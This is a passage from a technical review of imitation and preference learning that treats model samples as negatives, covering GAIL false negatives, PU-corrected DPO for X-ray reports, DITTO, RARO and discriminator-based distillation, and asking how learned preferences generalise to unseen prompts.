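Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained agents in BabyAI, a simple grid world. The agent receives a written instruction, such as to put a green ball next to a red key, and sees only the 49 squares in front of it. The baseline was a version of GAIL in which the discriminator scores a whole episode together with its instruction. That score, given at the end of the episode, is the agent's only reward. As usual in GAIL, the discriminator is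 trained with all the agent's episodes as negatives, including the successful ones.

To isolate the effect of those labels, Żołna and colleagues repeated the training with one change, called oracle filtering, which used the game's record of success to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negatives. The agent had no access to this record. The method is only a diagnostic, since anyone with such a record could reward the agent directly. The table gives the percentage of instructions that the trained agents carried out.

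| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | about 5,500 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 354,000 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 |
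| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 |

With few demonstrations, the false negatives lowered performance by 38 to 47 percentage points. With the full sets, they lowered it by only 1 to 2.5 points, even though nearly all the agent's episodes were mislabelled successes by the end of training. The loss therefore depended much more on the number of demonstrations than on the number of false negatives. A discriminator with 2,000 demonstrations can probably memorise them or find quirks in them unrelated to the task. With 125,000, it has to rely on features that recur, and the contradictory labels on successful episodes then largely cancel, as expected under the first view.

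Żołna and colleagues also devised a remedy that doesn't require knowing which episodes succeeded. They replaced the instruction in each of the agent's episodes with a different one. An agent that walked to the yellow key has almost certainly failed to pick up the blue box, so the negative label is nearly always right. They combined this with a second discriminator that learned to tell complete demonstrations from unfinished ones. With the smallest sets of demonstrations, agents trained this way succeeded between 96.5% and 98.9% of the time. On the hardest task they succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% under oracle filtering, so false negatives can't have been the only problem there.

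Another of their tests reintroduced the false negatives by adding a discriminator that ignored the instruction and only separated the agent's episodes from the demonstrations. With the fewest demonstrations, this cut the success rate from 90.3% to 64.2% on the first task in the table and from 91.4% to 59.4% on the last. It did not lower success when they used the full sets of demonstrations.

A developer could swap a language model's prompts in the same way, by marking the draft to the supervisor as a bad answer to one of the other six tasks. The label would be correct, but the model would learn only to stay on topic, which most models already do, and would learn nothing about the user's style.

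### A special correction or ordinary regularisation?

Xu and Denil tested whether the non-negative correction from PU learning could replace oracle filtering. Their three simulated tasks were making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator took camera images as input. An agent trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The main baseline was GAIL with randomly altered images, a common way to stop a discriminator from memorising details.

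On the walking task, every method performed nearly as well as the expert. On lifting, the corrected version learned faster than the baseline and ended near the expert's level, while GAIL without altered images learned nothing. On stacking, the baseline's discriminator began to overfit after about ten million steps, and the corrected version ended up performing much better than the baseline but worse than the expert.

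To find out what had gone wrong in the lifting task, Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators on demonstrations they had kept out of training. The baseline's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones, so it had come to reject the expert's own behaviour in recordings it hadn't seen. The corrected discriminator accepted both sets throughout.

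The correction requires a value for the class prior α. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. With lower values the discriminator rejected nearly everything, and with higher values it accepted even failures. Xu and Denil point out that α should rise as the agent improves, but they kept it fixed. At the end of training the discriminator accepted about half of the agent's behaviour, so the prior seems to have partly determined how much it accepted.

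A much larger study found less need for a special correction. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten walking and hand-manipulation tasks, varying dozens of design choices at random. They compared the PU loss with general-purpose ways of restraining a discriminator. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the score can change between similar inputs, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay came close, and the PU loss did worse. On the four easiest walking tasks, agents did very well without any restraint on the discriminator.

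Part of the PU loss's deficit came from its sensitivity to the learning rate. It worked best when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate itself acts as regularisation. The PU loss also did better than spectral normalisation on the only two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. The agent could not fully match the people in these tasks, because it had to continue for exactly 200 steps and they could stop when they liked. Two tasks are too few for a general conclusion, but a user's seven emails are more like these human demonstrations than like a trained agent's output.

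Spectral normalisation, dropout and weight decay leave every wrong label in place. If they work as well as a correction for the wrong labels, those labels must do most of their damage by encouraging memorisation, and anything that prevents memorisation will remove most of it. This agrees with the BabyAI results, where more demonstrations had the same effect. In DPO-type training the language model is its own discriminator, so the nearest equivalents to these regularisers are a low learning rate and few passes over the data, both of which SPIN used.

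Orsini and colleagues also got the best results when they drew negatives from as much of the agent's past behaviour as possible. Early behaviour includes many failures, so adding it lowers the share of false negatives. A larger and more varied set of examples might also help for other reasons.

### Findings that X-ray reports leave out

Kobayashi and colleagues tested PU-DPO, their corrected version of DPO, on models that write chest X-ray reports. Their unlabeled items are medical findings left out of a doctor's report, not model samples. Perhaps the doctor was checking the position of a tube and had no reason to comment on the heart. A model trained on such reports learns to leave out the same things.

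Two radiologists re-read X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, and Kobayashi and colleagues counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it definitely or probably was. By that generous standard, the original reports had omitted 11.3% of 142 pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), 38.2% of 55 cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 43.8% of 32 cases of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Even so, only 7.2% of the reports that didn't mention cardiomegaly had missed a case, because most patients don't have it.

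To make each training pair, the model writes a report and a second language model edits it into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that doesn't. If the doctor's report mentions the finding, the version with it is marked as better. If the doctor's report doesn't mention it, plain DPO marks the version without it as better. PU-DPO instead treats these pairs as unlabeled and applies the non-negative correction to the DPO loss.

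An example from the paper's appendix shows the effect of the wrong labels. In a batch of 64 images, 32 have reports that mention the finding, and another 6.4 on average show the finding but have reports that don't mention it. Suppose the model already prefers the version with the finding 90% of the time when the finding is present. Each correctly labelled positive then pushes that preference up with a weight of only 0.1, because the model has little left to learn from it. Each unreported positive pushes it down with a weight of 0.9. The total is 3.2 up against 5.8 down, so plain DPO makes the model less likely to mention findings that are present. The corrected loss gives a net upward push of 3.8, the same as correct labels would.

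Under plain DPO, the opposing pushes balance when the preference reaches 0.83, the share of true positives that the reports mention. Since this is well above one half, the model should still report obvious findings, but it may omit doubtful ones. If reports omit 30% of positives at random, Elkan and Noto's result implies that training multiplies every probability by 0.7. A finding that is 60% likely to be present then gets a score of 0.42, so the model will tend to leave it out.

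In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues took X-rays with known labels and randomly deleted mentions of a finding. They then measured the trained model's sensitivity (the share of true findings it reports) on 5,000 test images per finding.

| Positives hidden | Effusion, plain DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Cardiomegaly, plain DPO | Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
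| 10% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

On effusion, plain DPO's sensitivity recovered at 30%, although the paper describes its decline as steady, while specificity (the share of healthy cases the model correctly identifies as healthy) fell from 0.96 to 0.93. PU-DPO's sensitivity stayed at 0.76 or 0.77 on effusion and between 0.78 and 0.81 on cardiomegaly. Dr-DPO, a general method for noisy preferences, did no better than plain DPO, and its sensitivity on effusion fell from 0.76 to 0.63. It gives less weight to pairs with an unusually high loss, but is given no information about the direction or number of errors.

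The test was favourable to PU-DPO, which received the true α of 0.5 and data in which SCAR held by construction. When Kobayashi and colleagues set α to 0.4 with 20% of effusions hidden, sensitivity dropped to 0.69, the same as for plain DPO. This happened because exactly 40% of the remaining reports mentioned effusion, so an α of 0.4 implies that nothing is hidden and the correction disappears. Setting α too high, at 0.6, raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity only from 0.95 to 0.93. Whether it is better to set α too high or too low depends on whether a missed finding or a false alarm does more harm.

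### Where the correction fails

Real omissions are not always random. On 500 X-ray studies labelled by five radiologists, Kobayashi and colleagues compared images whose findings doctors had reported with images whose findings they had missed. They detected no difference for atelectasis or effusion, but with only 20 missed effusions, they could easily have failed to detect a real difference. For cardiomegaly the difference was significant (p = 0.016), so the SCAR (selected completely at random) assumption did not hold.

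PU-DPO recovered no more missed cases of the same finding, cardiomegaly, than plain DPO did, though it recovered noticeably more of atelectasis. In the controlled test, where omissions were random, it had raised sensitivity to cardiomegaly from 0.68 to 0.78. This contrast is the best evidence here that the correction depends on SCAR in practice as well as in theory. But it comes from a single finding in a small test set, and Kobayashi and colleagues say that their sample doesn't allow firm conclusions about all the measures.

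The omissions also harmed supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On the CheXpert data, SFT on the doctors' reports cut the sensitivity of MedGemma, one of the three models tested, from 0.82 to 0.66 across the three findings. The model learned to leave findings out from reports that omitted them. SFT uses no negatives, so avoiding all-negative labels would not have prevented this.

Some of this carries over to all-negative labelling. A DPO-type loss can include a PU correction, which works if α is about right and the hidden positives resemble the labelled ones. It fails if they don't, as with good drafts in a style the user never demonstrated. The size of the effect does not carry over. An X-ray either shows a finding or does not, so every pair of edited reports has a correct label, and sometimes the shorter report is correctly labelled better. Under all-negative labelling the demonstration is always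 labelled better, so the pairs can't teach the model that a sample was just as good.

### All-negative training on problems with a known answer

Evidence closer to the original question comes from Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on demonstrations alone, and one of their baselines is all-negative labelling. It starts from the SFT model and runs three rounds of DPO, each with one new sample per question as the loser to the expert's answer. These are the percentages of problems solved in DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with the best of the three rounds in the last column:

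| Model size | Starting model | SFT | SFT, then all-negative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 34.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 |

The all-negative rounds lowered accuracy at every size, by 2.7, 4.8 and 5.4 points. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so any one of these drops could be partly due to chance, but accuracy fell in all three cases. The SFT model's accuracy is a rough estimate of α in the first round, because it is the share of samples that are correct. By this estimate, between 36% and 42% of the negatives were correct answers, and accuracy fell more where that share was higher.

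This evidence is too weak to attribute the damage to false negatives. There are only three data points, and model size changes along with α. The third view also predicts a loss, since displacement is especially harmful in mathematics. And the same training did almost no harm on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The SFT model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 40.7% of the puzzles, so α was about as high as in mathematics, but after all-negative DPO it still solved 40.4%. A puzzle can have several solutions, so some correct samples differed from the demonstration, and marking them as worse should have hurt performance if false negatives were the cause.

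Results on writing poems were mixed. With GPT-5 as the judge, the all-negative rounds lowered the smallest model's average score from 53.7 to 48.6, raised the middle model's from 57.4 to 69.8, and hardly changed the largest model's. The value of α for the poems is unknown, but it was probably low, since the SFT models' poems beat the expert's in at most 6% of comparisons.

### Allowing a tie

RARO, the main method of Cai and colleagues, allows for a sample to be as good as the demonstration. The same language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic sees an expert's answer next to one of the policy's and tries to identify the expert's. The critic can also declare a tie. It gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for picking the wrong one, and an intermediate reward for a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its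 answer as the expert's, and a partial reward for a tie.

The tie reward determines how unsure the critic must be to call a tie. If the critic is 70% sure which answer is the expert's, choosing that answer gives an average reward of 0.7. A tie is therefore the better choice only when the critic's confidence is below the tie reward. Even a blind guess gives an average of 0.5, so the tie reward has to exceed 0.5 for ties to be worthwhile. Cai and colleagues tried 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, with similar results. At 0.55, the critic should call a tie only when it is less than 55% sure, which is close to guessing.

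The critic is described as judging which answer is better, but its reward depends on identifying which one came from the expert. It will declare a tie when a correct answer looks like the expert's, but not when an equally good answer is in a recognisably different style, because it then gains more by picking the expert's answer. Ties therefore help with the false negatives that arise under SCAR but do little for good answers in another style.

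The tie option's measured benefit is modest. On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO reached 41.3% with the tie option and 38.6% without it, a difference of about one standard error. Removing the store of old answers lowered accuracy further, to 35.4%. Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's comparisons from this store so that the policy can't keep returning to tricks the critic no longer detects. The store also adds earlier and generally worse answers to the comparisons, which lowers the share of false negatives, much as the large stores of past behaviour did for the robots.

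RARO is also evidence against a strong form of the second view. Apart from ties, its critic is rewarded for judging every sample worse than the demonstration, even when the sample is correct. Yet on Countdown the method solved 54.4% of puzzles, close to the 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer. On DeepMath the largest model reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for training with a checker. The effect of the labels seems to depend on how training uses them. All-negative DPO lowers the probability of every sample, whereas RARO uses the labels only to train the critic. The policy then learns from differences among its own answers to the same question, so a correct answer that often fools the critic is reinforced relative to a wrong one that seldom does.

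### When the model's answer is better

Allowing ties does not handle samples that are better than the demonstration. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) presents *anchored preference optimization*, a family of losses for preference data in general that account for how the model compares with the answers in the data. If the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones, raising the probability of the preferred answers will make the model worse, so it needs a different loss. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these losses consistently did better than conventional ones.

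For all-negative labelling, this means choosing the loss according to whether the demonstrator or the model is better overall. This would guard against cases where the samples have become better than the demonstrations and the labels are wrong on average. It would not identify the few good drafts among the user's seventy, because the choice applies to the whole dataset and not to each pair. The same paper also proposes building pairs from AI revisions, which gave the largest improvement of the four preference datasets it compared. Each pair contrasts two versions of one answer, so the label depends less on who wrote each one. But a model makes the revisions, so its judgement replaces the demonstrator's.

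### How to measure the cost directly

A language-model experiment that varies a known α would show how much of the damage comes from false negatives. Mathematics problems or Countdown puzzles would work well because a program can check every sample. A developer could group the training prompts by how often the SFT model solves them, for example less than 10%, about 50% and more than 90% of the time, then train the model separately on each group, using the same number of pairs. This would vary α without changing the starting model.

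Each group would need three runs: one that marks every sample as worse, one that leaves out the pairs with correct samples, and one that leaves out the same number of pairs at random. If false negatives cause the harm, it should grow with α, and leaving out the correct samples should remove it, while leaving out random pairs should not. If pushing down any samples causes the harm, the run with only wrong samples should show it too.

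Correct samples tend to resemble the demonstrations, and the theory of Razin and colleagues predicts the most displacement for similar pairs. Leaving correct samples out would therefore help whether the harm comes from marking good outputs as worse or from their similarity to the demonstrations. To separate the two explanations, the developer could choose the random omissions from wrong samples that resemble the demonstrations as closely as the correct ones do.

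The first view implies a different prediction, which depends on the number of demonstrations per prompt. If each prompt has many demonstrations and the samples are fresh, the false negatives should do little harm at any α, as in BabyAI with the full sets. Leaving out the correct samples might even hurt, because the remaining negatives would no longer match the model's own distribution and their pushes would no longer cancel. So the experiment should compare one demonstration per prompt with, say, fifty.

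The test set would also have to be large. With standard errors of 2 points, as in the DeepMath results, a 2-point drop can't be distinguished from noise. Detecting it reliably would take about sixteen times as many test problems.

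## Whether the learned preference carries over to unseen prompts

All-negative labelling supplies labels only for the demonstrated prompts, and many rules can fit those labels. The user's seven emails may be shorter, plainer in tone and more exact about the task than the model's seventy drafts. Any of these differences could separate the emails from the drafts, and the labels do not indicate which one the user cares about. Most such rules would help the model write an eighth email. Exactness would also help on a mathematics problem, but a preference for short answers could lead the model to leave steps out of a proof.

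SFT on seven short emails could also make a model write shorter proofs. The dispute depends on whether using the model's own outputs as negatives makes such side effects larger or helps the model learn what the demonstrations have in common.

### Negatives fix a boundary only near themselves

The closest existing theory comes from open-set recognition, where a classifier meets inputs that belong to no class seen in training. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the name open space to the region far from every known positive. They defined open space risk as the share of the accepted region that lies in open space:

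$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(y)\,dy}{\int_S f(y)\,dy}$$

Here $f(y)$ is 1 where the classifier accepts an input and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S$ is a large region containing both $O$ and the known positives. They proposed training the classifier to keep both this quantity and the ordinary error on labelled examples low.

Suppose a classifier separates the user's emails from the model's drafts by length alone. The emails are about 60 words long and the drafts about 200, so it puts the threshold at 130. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but it also accepts an empty reply and a one-line proof, because all the drafts are longer than the emails and nothing in the data sets a lower limit.

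Neural networks can be very confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class $k$ at distance $t$ is $a_k t + b_k$. Unless two classes tie for the largest $a_k$, the top class's lead grows without limit and its probability approaches one. With two classes and a lead that grows from zero by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is about 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

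The proof covers almost every direction and does not depend on the training data, so adding negatives can lower the network's confidence near them but cannot change what happens far enough away.

In practice, good negatives still help a great deal. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and to give all ten digits equal probability when shown a letter. In tests on other symbols, such as Devanagari characters, this worked better than adding an eleventh class for letters. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) used a much larger and more varied set of outliers in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and their classifiers also detected kinds of anomalies that were missing from the set. When they made outliers by adding noise to ordinary training images, the classifiers did not generalise to other anomalies.

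Negatives therefore determine the boundary near themselves, and more varied negatives influence it further away. The seventy drafts are poor negatives by this standard because they are all competent emails on the same seven tasks. They show where the boundary lies between the user's emails and the model's, but provide no evidence about proofs, programs or letters of condolence.

### How well the comparison fits a language model

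The implicit reward gives a score to every answer to every prompt, but the loss does not constrain the scores for prompts far from the training data.

A pre-trained language model already behaves sensibly on most prompts, whereas a classifier trained from scratch has no safe default. The implicit reward is zero everywhere at the start of training. If training has no effect on a distant prompt, the reward there stays at zero and the model answers as before, which is usually a good outcome.

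The implicit reward also has to obey a constraint that an ordinary classifier does not. Since the model's probabilities add up to one on every prompt,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward. A classifier could accept every possible answer to a mathematics problem, but the implicit reward can't be positive for all of them. Behaviour on an unseen prompt changes only if training has come to favour some answers to that prompt over others. The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't transfer directly either. Language models choose from a fixed vocabulary and usually rescale their internal vectors at each layer, so an input cannot move arbitrarily far away.

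A preference for short answers illustrates the remaining danger. Suppose that after each token of an email, the model stops with a constant probability, which training raises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 60. The average email then falls from 200 tokens to 60, and the odds of stopping rise by a factor of about 3.4. If the same factor applied to mathematics problems, on which the model had averaged 600 tokens, its answers would average about 180. A real model's chance of stopping depends on whether the argument is complete, so the same preference might lead it to skip steps instead.

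Sampling new drafts during training limits this effect on the training prompts. Once the drafts are as short as the emails, length no longer distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, so training stops shortening the drafts. The mathematics prompt isn't in the training data, so if changes to the shared parameters have made the model's answers to it too short, no training pair will correct them.

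### What DITTO was built to do

DITTO is the best-tested method for a user with only a few demonstrations, and its design responds to some of these problems. Shaikh and colleagues start with SFT and stop it early, so that the model does not overfit completely before training on negatives begins. They then draw ten samples for each demonstration and train with DPO for 40 steps, drawing new samples every ten steps.

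Comparing the demonstrations only with samples from the current model would lower the probability of what that model writes, but give no signal about what earlier versions wrote. DITTO therefore keeps the old samples as negatives, which Shaikh and colleagues call replay. They concede that this simple rule lowers the model's likelihood "everywhere except at expert demonstrations". They consider that acceptable with plentiful data, but expect overfitting with few demonstrations.

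A model can literally rank demonstrations above all its own outputs only on prompts that have demonstrations. On an unseen prompt, no demonstration can receive the probability taken away from the model's own outputs. The probabilities must still sum to one, so some answers have to gain, but the ranking rule doesn't determine which.

To soften the rule, DITTO also compares checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with one another. If $D_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $D_t$ the samples from checkpoint $t$, the full ranking is

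$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0$$

Samples from later checkpoints count as better than samples from earlier ones. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current sample, 20% compare a demonstration with an older sample, and 10% compare a later sample with an earlier one. As a result, the preferred response is sometimes a model sample, and training pushes the oldest samples down the most.

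The extra comparisons rely on every checkpoint improving on the last. Shaikh and colleagues found that this tended to hold, but they do not guarantee it. In their measurements, performance dipped by about 3% in the second round before rising, so at least some of these labels were probably wrong.

### How DITTO did on held-out prompts

The main benchmark covered 20 people, ten who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles. For each author, Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of Mistral Instruct v0.2, a seven-billion-parameter model, on seven texts and tested it on two or three prompts held out of training. They gave GPT-4 a real text by the author and two generated ones, and it chose the generated text that sounded more like the author. In a check on human-written texts, GPT-4 picked the right author over another about 82% of the time.

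In another study, 16 people each wrote two demonstrations for each of two email tasks, often by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then compared outputs on two other tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
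| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

Across the 20 authors, DITTO's win rate averaged 77.1% and SFT's averaged 65.3%. These averages cover all the competing methods, including weak ones such as a model given no examples, so 77.1% is not DITTO's win rate against SFT. In the user study, DITTO won 88 of its 128 comparisons and SFT won 71 of its 128.

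Part of DITTO's advantage was its consistency. Among the email and blog writers, SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. More than half of DITTO's lead in that group came from two writers on whom SFT did very badly. On another writer, SFT did better than DITTO, at 86% against 79%. Seven texts seem to be too few for SFT to work reliably, and DITTO's comparisons with model samples made up for much of that.

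Shaikh and colleagues ran ablations on the emails and blog posts, changing one part of the method at a time, and the results suggest which parts mattered.

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1 |
| No comparisons between checkpoints | 68.1 |
| No replay of old samples | 63.6 |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3 |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8 |

The comparisons between checkpoints, which were meant to reduce the pressure on model samples, made the smallest difference. Updating the reference model, as SPIN does, did the most harm. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which the DPO loss could plausibly explain. With a fixed reference, training pushes less on a pair as the demonstration becomes more likely relative to the sample. Updating the reference resets the implicit rewards to zero, so training pushes at full strength again on the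 same seven demonstrations. SPIN made its large benchmark gains with 50,000 demonstrations, and with that many, repeated pushes are less likely to overfit to individual texts.

These results show that the preference carries over to new prompts of a similar kind. One training prompt asked for a discussion of a recent film or television show, and a test prompt asked for a recipe the writer had tried and loved. In another pair, the training prompt was about Denver's marijuana laws and the test prompt was about the future of the Catholic Church. The subject changes within each pair, but the same person writes in much the same register. DITTO's advantage over prompting with examples was also larger when an author's demonstrations were more alike, with a correlation of 0.42. These results don't show whether a model trained on one person's emails still writes correct proofs.

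### New prompts and new wording

Measuring how well the implicit reward ranks answers outside the training data tests the learned preference more directly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer instead of from the answer's probability. Across five settings that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than the explicit model, and at worst 7%.

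*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which training marked as better, and four that disagreed. The implicit and explicit rewards both then ranked these answers perfectly, even on prompts not used in training. But when the researchers paraphrased the answers, the implicit reward got only about 2% of the rankings right, much worse than guessing, while the explicit reward stayed at 100%. The implicit reward's preference therefore carried over to new prompts but almost completely reversed when the answers were reworded.

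The reason is easiest to see for one-word answers. The sum that normalises their probabilities cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, leaving

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \langle W_{y_w} - W_{y_l},\, h \rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt and $W_y$ is the vector of token $y$. If training leaves the hidden embeddings fixed, it changes only the vectors of the two tokens in the pair. Two synonyms that never appear in the data keep the same reward as each other, so the implicit reward can't rank them. In longer answers, a token that differs from the preferred one but fits the same place can even lose reward, which would explain the reversal.

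The same mechanism can carry a preference into unrelated prompts. Suppose the drafts often contain the word "therefore" and the user's emails never do. If training subtracts a multiple of an email's hidden embedding $h$ from the vector of "therefore", the word's score on another prompt, with hidden embedding $h'$, falls in proportion to $\langle h', h \rangle$. The earlier work on likelihood displacement found that such inner products are nearly always positive, so the word could also become rarer in proofs, where it is useful. Supporters of the first view point out that, with fresh samples, this extra push cancels on average at the first step of each round. It may not cancel at later steps.

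A larger experiment produced a less one-sided picture. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on a chat dataset and, separately, on a dataset of mathematics answers, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters. These are the average percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
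| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different answer style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code than the explicit reward did, and better than it had done on chat. After training on mathematics, neither reward carried over to chat or code. A preference learned from varied conversations seems to carry over further than one learned from a single narrow task, and training on seven emails is closer to the narrow case. The test sets also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the difference.

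These experiments used ordinary preference pairs, not demonstrations paired with model samples. They also measured how a model ranks answers, which can differ greatly from what it generates. In another test, the models learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the same model could not generate any correct routes. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to three in a billion is enough for a positive reward but makes no practical difference to the output.

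### Distillation with a discriminator

The best evidence about outputs on other datasets comes from distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, GAD, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations. A discriminator learns to score each teacher answer above eight student samples for the same prompt, without anyone judging the samples. The student then trains by reinforcement learning to score highly.

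Ye and colleagues compared GAD with SFT, using the same teacher answers for both. They tested five student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts and three other sets of instructions. GPT-4o scored each answer on a scale where 50 means as good as its own answer. The table gives the change in score from the original student, averaged over the five models.

| Test prompts | SFT | GAD |
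|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Dolly | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| SelfInst | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Vicuna | +0.6 | +2.1 |

SFT lost most of its gain on the other datasets, while GAD kept more than half. This is good evidence against the claim that all-negative labels in general damage behaviour on unseen prompts. Ye and colleagues found that the SFT student shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower, and they conclude that SFT copies local wording while GAD learns the teacher's broader style.

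The advantage may be partly an effect of length. On Dolly, the original students averaged 200 tokens per answer, compared with 152 after SFT and 232 after GAD. The teacher averaged 149. GPT-4o scored the answers under instructions to consider the level of detail, which tends to favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues write that GAD keeps the original model's lengths, but on LMSYS-Chat the student's answers grew from 334 tokens to 411. That is a quarter longer than the teacher's 329, so the student had not recovered the teacher's distribution.

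The students' answer lengths after SFT are relevant to the worry about proofs. On LMSYS-Chat, SFT hardly changed these lengths, because the students already wrote about as much as the teacher. On Dolly, the same training cut their answers by a quarter, to nearly the teacher's length. With 200,000 varied demonstrations, the students seem to have learned when the teacher is brief, rather than a simple rule to write less, and that knowledge carried over. Seven emails, by contrast, contain no examples of when their author would write at length.

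As in RARO, the all-negative labels train only the discriminator and do not directly lower the probability of any sample. The benefit might therefore come from reinforcement learning, which Ye and colleagues credit for the better generalisation.

One test by Ye and colleagues illustrates open space risk. They trained a discriminator on samples from the SFT student, froze it, and then trained the student to earn high scores from it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. The discriminator had probably seen few negatives of that length, so it had not learned to reject them. This did not happen over thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator on new samples. New negatives can reflect the student's changing outputs on the training prompts, but not on prompts that never enter training.

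### Old negatives and single snapshots

If negatives are effective only against similar outputs, a broader pool should help. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for GAD. The student may return to errors that its latest samples no longer contain, a problem that RARO addresses by storing old answers. For example, if the student once invented facts and now refuses too often, all the fresh negatives are refusals, and the discriminator can gradually lose its ability to penalise invented facts.

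Their remedy is to fill half of each discriminator batch with older student samples, each paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. The student still learns only from its current samples. With the same amount of discriminator training, this improved average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over using only current samples as negatives, across two students, three judges and four chat benchmarks. The discriminator also scored below chance on current samples once instead of six times.

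The old samples also make the reward less extreme. In an example from the paper, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. With fresh negatives, the ideal reward gap between A and B is log 16, or about 2.8. If half the negatives instead come from earlier students that gave each answer half the time, the gap falls to about 2.0. A still gets the higher reward, but one unusual version of the student has less influence. DITTO's replay has a similar purpose, and removing it lowered performance by 6.5 points.

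Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) stay much closer to plain all-negative labelling with *SODA*. They sample one answer per prompt from the student before any training and never sample again. They mark each answer as worse than the teacher's, run a brief SFT stage and then train with DPO. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, SODA matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and trained ten times faster than GAD.

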